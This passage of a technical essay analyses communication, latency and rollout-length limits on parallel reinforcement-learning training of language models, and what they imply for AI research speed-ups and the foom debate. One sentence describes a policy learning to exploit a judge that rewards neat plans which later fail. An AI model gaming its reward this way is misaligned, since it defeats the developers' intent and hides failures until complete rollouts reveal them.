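The first part is the bandwidth term and the second is the latency term. For a policy with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, S is 140 GB, and a link that carries 50 GB a second needs 2.8 seconds to send it once. A ring of four GPUs makes six passes of 35 GB, which takes 4.2 seconds. With more GPUs, the bandwidth term approaches but never exceeds 5.6 seconds, because the pieces get smaller as the number of passes grows. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that no other arrangement of the GPUs can move less data, although network switches that do some of the adding can roughly halve what each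 GPU receives.

The latency term keeps growing with N and equals the bandwidth term when N = S ÷ (B × a). With a latency of 5 microseconds, that happens at 560,000 GPUs for the 70-billion-weight policy, but at only 19 for IMPALA's smaller network, whose gradient is 4.8 MB at four bytes per weight. Communication time therefore depends mainly on bandwidth for large language models and on latency for small game-playing policies.

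The next table assumes that one copy of the 70-billion-weight policy takes 1,000 seconds to compute one update. Additional copies divide that work, and each copy has one 50 GB/s link.

| Copies | Computing, seconds | Bandwidth term, seconds | Latency term, seconds | Total, seconds | Speed-up | Parallel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 100% |
| 8 | 125 | 4.9 | Under 0.001 | 129.9 | 7.7 | 96% |
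| 64 | 15.6 | 5.5 | Under 0.001 | 21.1 | 47 | 74% |
| 512 | 2.0 | 5.6 | 0.005 | 7.5 | 132 | 26% |
| 4,096 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 0.04 | 5.9 | 170 | 4% |

Going from 512 copies to 4,096 saves less than two seconds per update. Developers can overlap part of the exchange with the computing by sending the gradients of some layers while the GPUs are still computing others. At best, the exchange then adds no time with up to about 180 copies. Beyond that, the computing takes less than 5.6 seconds and finishes before the exchange does. A larger batch gives each copy more to compute between exchanges, but increasing it beyond the critical batch size only slightly reduces the number of updates needed.

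In practice, developers would spread each copy of the model over several GPUs. With eight GPUs per copy, each with its own link, every GPU exchanges an eighth of the gradient, and the bandwidth term falls to 0.7 seconds. Developers often store gradients at four bytes per weight, which doubles the bandwidth term.

How much these seconds matter depends on the length of a training step. Sending 140 GB once adds 47% to a step of six seconds but less than 1% to a step of six minutes, the average in Li and colleagues' reference run. Long rollouts therefore make slow links easier to tolerate. (Evolution strategies avoid the cost almost entirely, since their workers exchange only scores.)

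### Tensor and pipeline parallelism

Data parallelism needs one exchange per update, while GPUs that share a single copy of the policy must communicate throughout the calculation. Tensor parallelism can shorten both an update and the generation of each token, but the GPUs must combine their results before each new layer can start. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the latency of an all-reduce between eight GPUs in one machine at about 10 microseconds. A policy with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would then spend 1.6 milliseconds per token on exchanges, or 16% of the time at 100 tokens a second. If the GPUs were in different cities and each exchange took 50 milliseconds, every token would take at least 8 seconds. Even inside a data center, such communication helped make Zhou and colleagues' rollouts slower on 128 GPUs than on 64.

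Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU, or group of GPUs, its own block of successive layers. It moves much less data, because each stage passes on only the output of its last layer. But the later stages have nothing to do until the first data reaches them. Developers therefore cut the batch into m microbatches, which follow one another through the P stages. In the simplest schedule, the GPUs are idle for this fraction of the time:

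(P − 1) ÷ (P − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the GPUs are idle 88% of the time if the batch stays whole and 18% if developers split it into 32 pieces. Newer schedules can remove the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, but they use more memory. Pipelining can speed up an update, but it doesn't speed up a single answer, because each token has to pass through every stage before work on the next can begin.

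### How large a training run can get

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these delays in a theoretical model of pre-training, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They measured the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications) and asked how large a run could finish in three months. For each size, they used a program to search for the fastest mix of the different kinds of parallelism.

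With Nvidia H100 GPUs, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain when a training run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. No number of H100s could finish a run above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP within three months.

The upper limit comes from latency alone. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a model with 100 blocks, each of which needs two matrix multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Each multiplication, with its communication, takes at least 9 microseconds. One update therefore takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds, so three months allow at most about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per update, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight, that is enough for 440 trillion weights, and training such a model takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

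These limits depend heavily on the assumptions. The latency limit grows with the square of the batch size, so batches ten times as large would raise it a hundredfold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. If useful batch sizes grow as quickly with model size as DeepSeek has reported, efficiency starts to fall at 3 × 10³³ FLOP rather than 2 × 10²⁸, though they regard this as rather optimistic. They also ignore hardware failures, which makes their results too favorable. Cost might limit training first, since 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

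A reinforcement learner computes gradients in the same way, so exchanging them takes the same communication, and the same minimum time per update applies. The totals of 10²⁸ and 10³¹ FLOP don't apply, because they assume three months spent only on updates and 20 tokens per weight. The minimum time per update hardly matters here, because R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take 37 seconds at 3.6 milliseconds each, while the actual run took 198 hours.

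Latency matters far more for rollouts. Under the same assumptions, one token needs 200 multiplications in a row, which take 1.8 milliseconds, so a 64,000-token answer takes at least 115 seconds unless the software guesses tokens ahead. Specialized hardware could be faster, since the 9 microseconds per multiplication is not a physical limit and partly reflects standard software that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed on an A100.

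### Sending new weights to the actors

The learner and the actors usually split the weights across their GPUs differently. *WeightBridge* (2026) explains that learners can use longer pipelines because their large batches keep the stages busy, while actors need a layout that produces tokens quickly. A learner GPU therefore rarely holds exactly the weights that an actor GPU needs.

Many systems deal with this by gather-and-broadcast. For each weight matrix, the learner's GPUs first assemble the complete matrix and then send all of it to every actor GPU, which keeps its own part and discards the rest. If an actor spreads the 70-billion-weight policy over eight GPUs, each receives 140 GB and keeps 17.5 GB. NVIDIA's *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Weight Refit with the Reshard Collective* (2026) estimates that for Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion weights that take up 5.6 TB, the two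 stages together move about 11.2 TB.

NVIDIA's alternative, Reshard, sends each actor GPU only the weights it needs, directly from the learner GPUs that hold them. In the 70-billion-weight example, this would take 0.35 seconds instead of 2.8 over a 50 GB/s link. An AI-generated summary published with NVIDIA's article gives speed-ups of 2.7 to 5.7 times on models that include the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3. These figures are for the transfer alone, so a whole training step speeds up by less.

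*LlamaRL* (2025) also uses direct transfers for asynchronous training, with each GPU updating only its own part of the weights. But *Laminar* (2025) argues that such transfers take up too much GPU memory and stall the GPUs when actors need new weights at different times. It instead keeps a copy of the weights in the actor machines' CPU memory, so each actor can load them when it is ready. *Laminar* rejects shared file storage because sending weights that way over a standard network added 10 to 20 seconds to every rollout.

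The system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) transfers weights directly over a fast network and pauses unfinished rollouts during each transfer. These pauses add little time if the transfer takes seconds and the rollouts take minutes. NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* describes copying the weights of DeepSeek-V4 Pro between GPUs in under ten seconds, though the purpose was to start an additional server, not to update a policy during training.

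### Sending only what has changed

Most of the data in a weight transfer is the same as in the previous one. Actors often store weights in BF16, a two-byte format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of 0.000001, Adam typically moves a weight by about a millionth per update, so a weight may need around a hundred updates in the same direction to reach the next BF16 number. The learner records these small changes in a four-byte copy of the weights, but most of the actors' weights don't change after a single update.

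*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) sends only the weight values that have changed, which reduces the data by a factor of 32 to 54, or up to about 100 with compression. The actors still end up with exactly the same weights as after a full transfer. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a similar method, PULSE. PULSE needs a different design for exchanges between learners, because a gradient usually has a new value for almost every weight. At four bytes per weight, the gradients of a 32-billion-weight model take up 128 GB.

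Developers can send even less by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights fixed. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the learner adds the product of two thin matrices to each large one. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the smallest such adapter has 16,384 numbers, compared with 67 million in the full matrix. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a setup in which the whole adapter takes up a few megabytes. The learner writes it to shared online storage, where actors on other machines read it. Unlike SparseRL-Sync, which has no effect on what the policy learns, an adapter this small restricts how the policy can change.

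### Training over the internet

Slow links are unavoidable when the actors and the learner are far apart. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight reasoning model with rollouts from GPUs around the world. The company Prime Intellect ran the learner on its own cluster, and anyone could join as an actor. Relay servers took an average of 14 minutes to deliver each new 62 GB version of the policy to all the actors. That is about 590 megabits a second, nearly 700 times slower than a 50 GB/s link. Because participants could cheat, for instance by running a smaller model, Prime Intellect's machines checked samples of the rollouts, usually within a minute.

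The team made two main runs, one with shorter answers and one with longer ones, and let the learner use rollouts from two steps earlier.

| | Shorter answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights | 14 minutes | 14 minutes |
| Collecting a checked batch after that | 22 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Total delay | 36 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Two steps of the learner | 44 minutes | 42 minutes |

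Two steps of staleness were just about enough to hide the delay. Jaghouar and colleagues report that the learner's GPUs were rarely idle. The learner used a batch every 21 minutes, so with longer answers the actors would have had to start each batch before finishing the previous one.

Accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 76.6% to 78.8%, and on the 2025 AIME it barely changed. The team had started from QwQ-32B, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning. The experiment is good evidence that this kind of training can run over ordinary internet connections, but it doesn't measure a speed-up, because the team did not time the same job in a single data center.

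Exchanging gradients over the same connections would have been far slower. If the team had split the learner between two sites and stored gradients at two bytes per weight, each site would have had to send 62 GB per update, which would have taken 14 minutes. The learner would have had to wait for each exchange to finish before starting the next update. With eight updates per step, the exchanges would have added almost two hours to a step of about 22 minutes.

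Actors need new weights only once per step, and they don't have to communicate with one another. A slow connection to one actor delays only that actor's rollouts, whereas the slowest link in an all-reduce holds up every GPU. The rollouts are small, since a step's 4,096 answers would take about 0.16 GB at 10,000 tokens each and four bytes per token.

Rollouts also remain useful when they arrive late. Shen and colleagues reported that a policy for tool use could learn from rollouts 64 updates old. With an update every 20 seconds, such a policy could use rollouts that arrive 21 minutes late. A speaker at a 2026 AI Engineer conference recommended running updates on a fast network in one cluster and rollouts wherever GPUs are available.

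Learners at different sites could also exchange data less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each site makes many updates on its own before the sites combine their results. Jaghouar and colleagues say this can cut communication in pre-training by up to two orders of magnitude, and they suggest trying it in reinforcement learning.

Larger policies take longer to broadcast. At INTELLECT-2's connection speed, sending all of Kimi K3's weights would take 21 hours. Sending only the changed values would take about 13 minutes if this also reduced the data a hundredfold at that size. Each site would still need enough GPUs to hold a 5.6-terabyte model, which rules out home computers.

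## What the limits imply for how quickly capable systems can be trained

Developers usually state the size of a training run in GPU-hours, which don't determine how many days it takes. R1-Zero's training used about 101,000 GPU-hours on 512 GPUs and finished in just over eight days. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a run of almost the same size, 100,000 GPU-hours, on a model with 8 billion weights. They give 80 GPUs as the hardware for a single run. If they kept to 80 for this one, it took 52 days. (The runs used different Nvidia chips, so equal GPU-hours don't mean equal amounts of computing.)

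### From GPU-hours to days

Converting GPU-hours into days requires four more numbers: how many updates the run needs, how much work each update involves, how many GPUs can share that work, and how long the longest rollout takes. Suppose a run needs a million GPU-hours and 10,000 updates, or 100 GPU-hours per update, and the longest answer in each round has 32,768 tokens and takes five and a half minutes to generate. The table compares simple division with estimates from the ROLL Flash formula, which adds the longest rollout's time to the time for the shared work, or only a ninth of the rollout's time when the staleness limit is 8.

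| GPUs | GPU-hours divided by GPUs | Synchronous training | Asynchronous, staleness limit of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42 days | 80 days | 46 days |
| 10,000 | 4.2 days | 42 days | 8.4 days |
| 100,000 | 10 hours | 38 days | 4.6 days |

The formula gives an upper limit, so good scheduling could bring the synchronous run on 1,000 GPUs well below 80 days. But no synchronous run could take less than 38 days, because that is how long it takes to generate 10,000 answers one after another at five and a half minutes each. The table is also too optimistic in assuming that every added GPU stays as productive as the first thousand, although at 100,000 GPUs the shared work in each update would last less than four seconds.

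Training time depends as much on the number of updates as on the number of GPUs. If the batch could grow tenfold without the policy learning less from each answer, the run would need only 1,000 updates instead of 10,000, and synchronous training on 100,000 GPUs would take about four days instead of 38. The batch can grow this way only while it stays below the critical batch size. A forecast that gives only GPU-hours is therefore consistent with training times ranging from days to months.

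### Three uses for additional GPUs

A laboratory with more GPUs can finish a given run sooner, make the run larger without taking longer, or run more experiments at once. The Minigo results illustrate the trade-off between the first and last options. NVIDIA's 1,792 GPUs completed one run in about 17 minutes, while eight GPUs took five hours. In five hours, the 1,792 GPUs could therefore complete 17 runs as one large system or 224 runs as separate eight-GPU machines. The separate machines would produce about 13 times as many results, but the first result would take five hours instead of about 17 minutes.

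Separate experiments are therefore usually the best use of extra GPUs, as long as none of them has to wait for another's results. Combining the GPUs into one large system is better when researchers need a run's result to decide what to do next. Enlarging a run keeps the GPUs busy, as in Gustafson's argument, but the benefit depends on how much the policy improves with more training.

Laboratories seem to use most of their computing for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The other 90% went to training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product.

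However, many experiments have to run in sequence. Khatri and colleagues first tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, then tested the best choices together in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours before starting their largest runs. On 80 GPUs, a run takes about two days in the first stage, eight in the second and 52 in the third. The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, or about 208 days on 80 GPUs. Even with enough 80-GPU sets to run all of a stage's experiments at once, the three stages would take about 62 days. Using more GPUs for each run would shorten the stages, but at lower efficiency.

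### How performance grows with more training

Khatri and colleagues fitted the following curve to their results:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)ᴮ)

R(C) is the policy's pass rate after C GPU-hours, measured on 1,000 mathematics problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. The policy has made half its possible gain after Cmid GPU-hours, and B sets how steep the curve is.

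For the 100,000-hour run, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a Cmid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula gives the share of the possible gain that the policy should have made after a given amount of training.

| GPU-hours | Days on 80 GPUs | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,900 | 6 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 13 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 26 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 52 | 98% |
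| 200,000 | 104 | 99% |

The second half of the run took as long as the first but added about 5% of the possible gain. The team could have predicted this from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, because a curve fitted to those results closely matched the results up to 100,000. But the prediction depends heavily on the choice of curve. A power law, which researchers normally use for pre-training, put the performance ceiling at 100% when fitted to nearly the same data.

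Developers can raise the ceiling, but the changes affect training time in different ways. The figures below come from separate fits.

| Version | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, batch of 768 answers | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| The same, with longer answers | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| The same, with a batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71.0% |

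Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 percentage points, and both made the policy take more than four times as many GPU-hours to get halfway. A larger batch at least gives additional GPUs something to do. Longer answers lengthen the sequential part of every round, so additional GPUs can't recover all of the lost time. The larger model was the best choice by this measure, since it overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. (The comparison leaves out the cost of pre-training a larger model.)

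The ceiling of 64.5% applies to one model, one method and problems like those in the training set, not to reinforcement learning in general. Ceilings also varied by up to 1.5 percentage points in either direction across repeated runs, so a small difference between two methods is weak evidence that one is better.

Later studies cast more doubt on whether developers can find the ceiling in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) notes that the curve flattens only after very long training, so shorter runs don't determine its ceiling reliably. The researchers used a straight-line approximation for most of their models and had enough data to fit the full curve only for the smallest, which has 20 million weights. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that an S-shaped curve and a formula with no ceiling both fit its measurements well, so such results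 can't show whether progress was about to level off. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) goes further, arguing that no scaling law holds for arbitrary reinforcement-learning tasks.

Khatri and colleagues' successful prediction is still good evidence that developers can forecast the results of a stable method on familiar problems. It is much weaker evidence about new kinds of task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found that GPU-hours per update rise as a policy's answers get longer, so a forecast based on the first updates of a run will underestimate how long the run takes.

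### When one attempt takes eight hours

The largest reinforcement-learning runs so far have mostly used rollouts that last seconds or minutes, but developers now also train agents on much longer tasks. *QwenGyre* (2026) describes rollouts that last hours, with hundreds of interdependent steps and around a million tokens of input and output.

If every rollout takes eight hours, a 90-day synchronous run can make at most 270 updates, even if the updates take no time. In practice it would make far fewer. If eight hours is only the median and the slowest rollout takes over four times as long, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests of agents, each round lasts over 32 hours and the run can make at most 67 updates. *WAR* (2026) warns that adding machines does not fix this, because many would still sit idle while the last rollouts finish.

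Asynchronous training allows many more updates. With a lag of 64, which REINFORCE Zero tolerated on tool-use tasks, the learner could make 64 updates during each eight-hour rollout, or 17,280 over 90 days. That is one update every seven and a half minutes. But asynchronous training takes far more hardware, because 64 batches have to be in progress at once. With 1,024 rollouts per batch, the actors would need to run about 65,000 rollouts at the same time, compared with 1,024 for synchronous training.

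But the run still has time for only 270 successive cycles of acting and learning from the result. Suppose the policy tries a new way of planning a software project, and the plan's quality becomes clear only when the finished program runs eight hours later. Each further rollout that builds on the previous result takes another eight hours. The 17,280 updates make better use of the results that arrive in the meantime, but they don't shorten the wait for any result.

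This limit applies most strictly to decisions made early in a rollout. If the actors load new weights mid-rollout, as AReaL does, rollouts just entering the final stage of a task can use what the policy has already learned about that stage. The policy could then go through many more than 270 cycles of improvement at finishing projects, but not at planning them.

Whether 270 cycles are enough depends on the task and the starting policy. If each cycle takes eight hours, R1-Zero's 650 rounds of generation would take 217 days. Six updates were enough for Li and colleagues' model, which was already capable, and those would take two days.

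### Human time and machine time

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, describes tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could complete half of the tasks that take people at least 16 hours. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

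A task that takes a person 16 hours doesn't require a 16-hour rollout. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the human time for a task from the length of a model's attempt, and describes an agent that took 98 actions in 22 minutes. If a model works ten times as fast as a person, its attempt at a 16-hour task takes 1.6 hours. The speed ratio varies from task to task, and a model that makes mistakes can need much longer than its best time. Repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, according to the same paper. Rollouts may therefore take longest early in training, when the policy is least competent.

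| Length of a rollout | Successive cycles in 90 days |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 5,890 |
| 1.6 hours | 1,350 |
| 8 hours | 270 |
| 12 hours | 180 |
| 3 days | 30 |

If models learn to do longer tasks while working at the same speed, the number of cycles falls in proportion. Faster generation would offset some of this, though chip latency sets a minimum time for each token.

### Shorter tasks, earlier rewards and faster simulators

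Developers can get more cycles by training on only part of a long task. *KLong* (2026) describes ordinary end-to-end reinforcement learning as infeasible for its tasks, which could take more than 12 hours. Its method stopped every rollout at a time limit, used another model to judge the partial result, and raised the limit in stages. A hypothetical 90-day run could spend 30 days each on limits of two, four and 12 hours. This would allow 360, 180 and 60 cycles, or 600 in total, compared with 180 if every rollout took 12 hours. But only the last 60 would teach the policy how its early decisions affect the end of the task.

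A rollout can also start partway through. The method in *E³-Orch* (2026) branches off from an earlier decision and reruns only what follows. Training with it took 36.2 hours, compared with 40.6 for another method on the same hardware. The two methods differ in other ways, so branching may not account for all the time saved.

*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) combines restarts with separate grades for each part of a task. The grading made training steps 1.6 to 2.4 times as long on three short tasks. On a longer task, averaging about 33 turns, steps took 11% less time than usual because the retries repeated only a small part of each rollout. The researchers compared rewards after equal numbers of steps, so they haven't yet shown that the method learns more in a given amount of time.

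Grades for parts of a task also help the learner work out which decisions mattered. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that a single reward at the end applies equally to every decision in the rollout, including those that made no difference. Longer rollouts make this worse, though according to the survey the amount of noise doesn't depend on length alone. Intermediate rewards can arrive hours earlier than the final one, but someone has to decide in advance what counts as progress. If a judge rewards neat plans that later fail, the policy will learn to write neat plans, and only complete rollouts will reveal the problem.

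Some of the waiting comes from the environment. If a model spends two hours of an eight-hour rollout writing and six hours running programs, doubling its writing speed shortens the rollout to seven hours. Running the programs ten times as fast instead shortens it to 2.6 hours, which raises the number of cycles in 90 days from 270 to about 830. A simulator can speed up physical tasks in the same way, as it did for the robots that learned to walk in minutes, but the policy can learn only what the simulator reproduces correctly.

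These methods don't work when the delay is part of what the policy has to learn about. If a chemical test takes three days, a laboratory can run a thousand tests at once and get all the results on the third day, but it still gets only 30 chances in 90 days to choose new tests based on earlier results. Restarting an episode from the middle also fails in the real world, because nobody can return a customer or a cell culture to an earlier state.

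### How long a training run should last

A developer who needs more cycles could simply train for longer. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, gave an economic reason not to do this for too long. Hardware keeps improving, so a run that starts later gets more computing for the same money. If price-performance grows at a rate g, a run that starts at time S and must finish by time T gets computing in proportion to

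e^(gS) × (T − S)

If the developer waits, the first factor grows and the second shrinks. Their product is greatest when the run's length, T − S, equals 1 ÷ g, where g is the yearly growth rate. With hardware improving at 0.281 a year, the best length is about 3.6 years. Including better algorithms, at 0.541 a year, cuts it to 1.2 years, and including growing budgets as well cuts it to 6.5 months. In May 2026, the team added a case in which the developer can install new hardware during the run but can't change the algorithm, which gave a best length of 10.2 months.

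Epoch AI later updated the estimate, assuming that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. The combined rate of improvement is then ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.40 a year, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. At that pace, it would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take about two years.

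The model is more convincing as a limit than as a description of what developers do. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* reports that past runs were consistent with all but the shortest of the original limits, but that the data did not support the model's account of how researchers behave.

The formula also counts only computing, but a run with long rollouts needs enough time to complete its cycles too. In 8.6 months, a policy can go through about 785 eight-hour cycles. Waiting to start helps only if better chips shorten each cycle or better algorithms reduce the number of cycles. If six of the eight hours are outside the developer's control, even infinitely fast chips would save only a quarter of the time, so starting early makes more sense than the formula implies.

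Sevilla and colleagues also considered developers who rent hardware. They reasoned that, because large runs are mostly parallel, these developers should wait until close to the deadline and then use many more GPUs for a short time. That advice suits training on short answers, but with eight-hour rollouts, compressing a 90-day run into nine days would reduce the number of cycles from 270 to 27, no matter how many GPUs the developer rented.

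Few developers have published how long a frontier reinforcement-learning run took. R1-Zero trained for about eight days, and OpenAI repeated its Dota training in two months. Khatri and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, and by a similar amount between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4, but they give no training times. A tenfold increase could mean ten times as many GPUs, ten times as many days, or some of each. Cunningham and colleagues list reinforcement-learning compute among the figures they would like companies to publish.

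### What AlphaGo Zero showed about speed

AlphaGo Zero's three days of training became evidence in an older dispute about how suddenly AI might become powerful. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that one system could improve very quickly, which he called "foom", and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* documents their exchange, which resumed in 2017 after DeepMind published its results.

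In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed that AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and became stronger. Its design was simpler than its predecessor's, and DeepMind built it without a market full of specialized components. Computer Go also went from far below professional level to far above it in about two years without any program improving its own design, which he took as a sign that rapid gains don't even require self-improvement. He acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but pointed out that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

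Hanson replied that AI had often advanced quickly in narrow areas. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another simple, general tool like the many researchers already had. He argued that systems able to do most of the work in an economy would need complicated combinations of tools, and that finding one more tool was weak evidence about how quickly a single system could overtake the rest of the world. He accepted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

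The training measurements support part of Yudkowsky's case. Parallel self-play fit about 15 years of games into three days, using a simple learning loop. Language models have since weakened Hanson's claim about complexity, because one network trained by one method can now do mathematics, write programs and use tools.

But the three-day training time depended heavily on the game. (The four TPUs that Yudkowsky mentioned were used to play a match, not for training.) Each game took less than two minutes, so 196 successive rounds could in principle fit into five and a half hours. With eight-hour rollouts, the same number of rounds would take 65 days. AlphaGo Zero is therefore strong evidence about tasks with a fast, exact simulator and a clear winner, but much weaker evidence about tasks whose results take hours or days to appear.

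The two years of progress that impressed Yudkowsky came largely from better methods. Parallel hardware can't explain that progress, and its limits don't rule out similar progress elsewhere. A new method can reduce the number of cycles that a policy needs, just as KataGo's reduced the computing needed for training.

### Compute, experiments and researchers

The debate in 2026 is mainly about what happens when AI systems do the research that improves training. One view is that research labor has been the scarce input. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that automation will increase the effective workforce of each leading laboratory from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

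A larger workforce would still have to share the same GPUs. Suppose a laboratory has 100,000 GPUs for experiments. With 1,000 researchers, each can use 100 GPUs and could finish one of Khatri and colleagues' 4,000-GPU-hour tests in less than two days. With 100,000 automated researchers, each has one GPU, and the same test would take 167 days. Most of the new researchers would be more useful writing code, analyzing results and deciding which tests are worth running. They could contribute a lot, but probably not a hundred times as much as the original 1,000.

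Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any increase in human researchers or computing. In their model, this happens if

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of algorithms on AI > 1

They estimate the first factor at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and estimate the third factor at 6.5. The second factor must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index must make research more than about 15% more productive.

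Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points over the relevant period, so a fourfold increase works out to about 9% per point. They think even this is probably too high, since the engineers were judging their own productivity. But they also believe the effect has been growing, so an estimate below the threshold for the past two years doesn't rule out acceleration soon.

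The model includes several possible bottlenecks, such as human labor, data and computing for experiments. It measures experiments by the computing they use and has no separate term for how long they take, but the measured limits on training suggest that duration matters too. An experiment of 16,000 GPU-hours takes just over eight days on 80 GPUs, so a laboratory can run only ten in a row in 90 days, whether people or AI systems design them. With eight times as many GPUs per experiment, working at 50% efficiency, each experiment would take about two days and the laboratory could run 43 in a row, but the same total computing would be enough for only half as many experiments.

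AI researchers could also shorten the sequence by learning more from each experiment. With Khatri and colleagues' curves, a developer can stop a run halfway and predict the rest, but only if the method stays stable. Their starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and some methods that looked better in short runs levelled off at lower performance than others. A laboratory that relied on very short experiments could therefore choose the wrong method and find out only weeks later.

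Other economists have found that bottlenecks need not prevent rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy with fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Growth became explosive within six years, because advances in one field helped the others and higher output paid for more research. Bottlenecks didn't change this result as long as automation spread quickly enough. Six years is long enough to build many more chips and faster ones, so the result is compatible with limits that would hold back a single laboratory for months.

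In a note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the evidence for each bottleneck less than overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Research on whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power has also been inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could test this by randomly giving teams different amounts of labor and computing power. If the laboratories also recorded how long each experiment took and which earlier results it depended on, they could find out how often researchers wait for GPUs and how often they wait for a run to finish.
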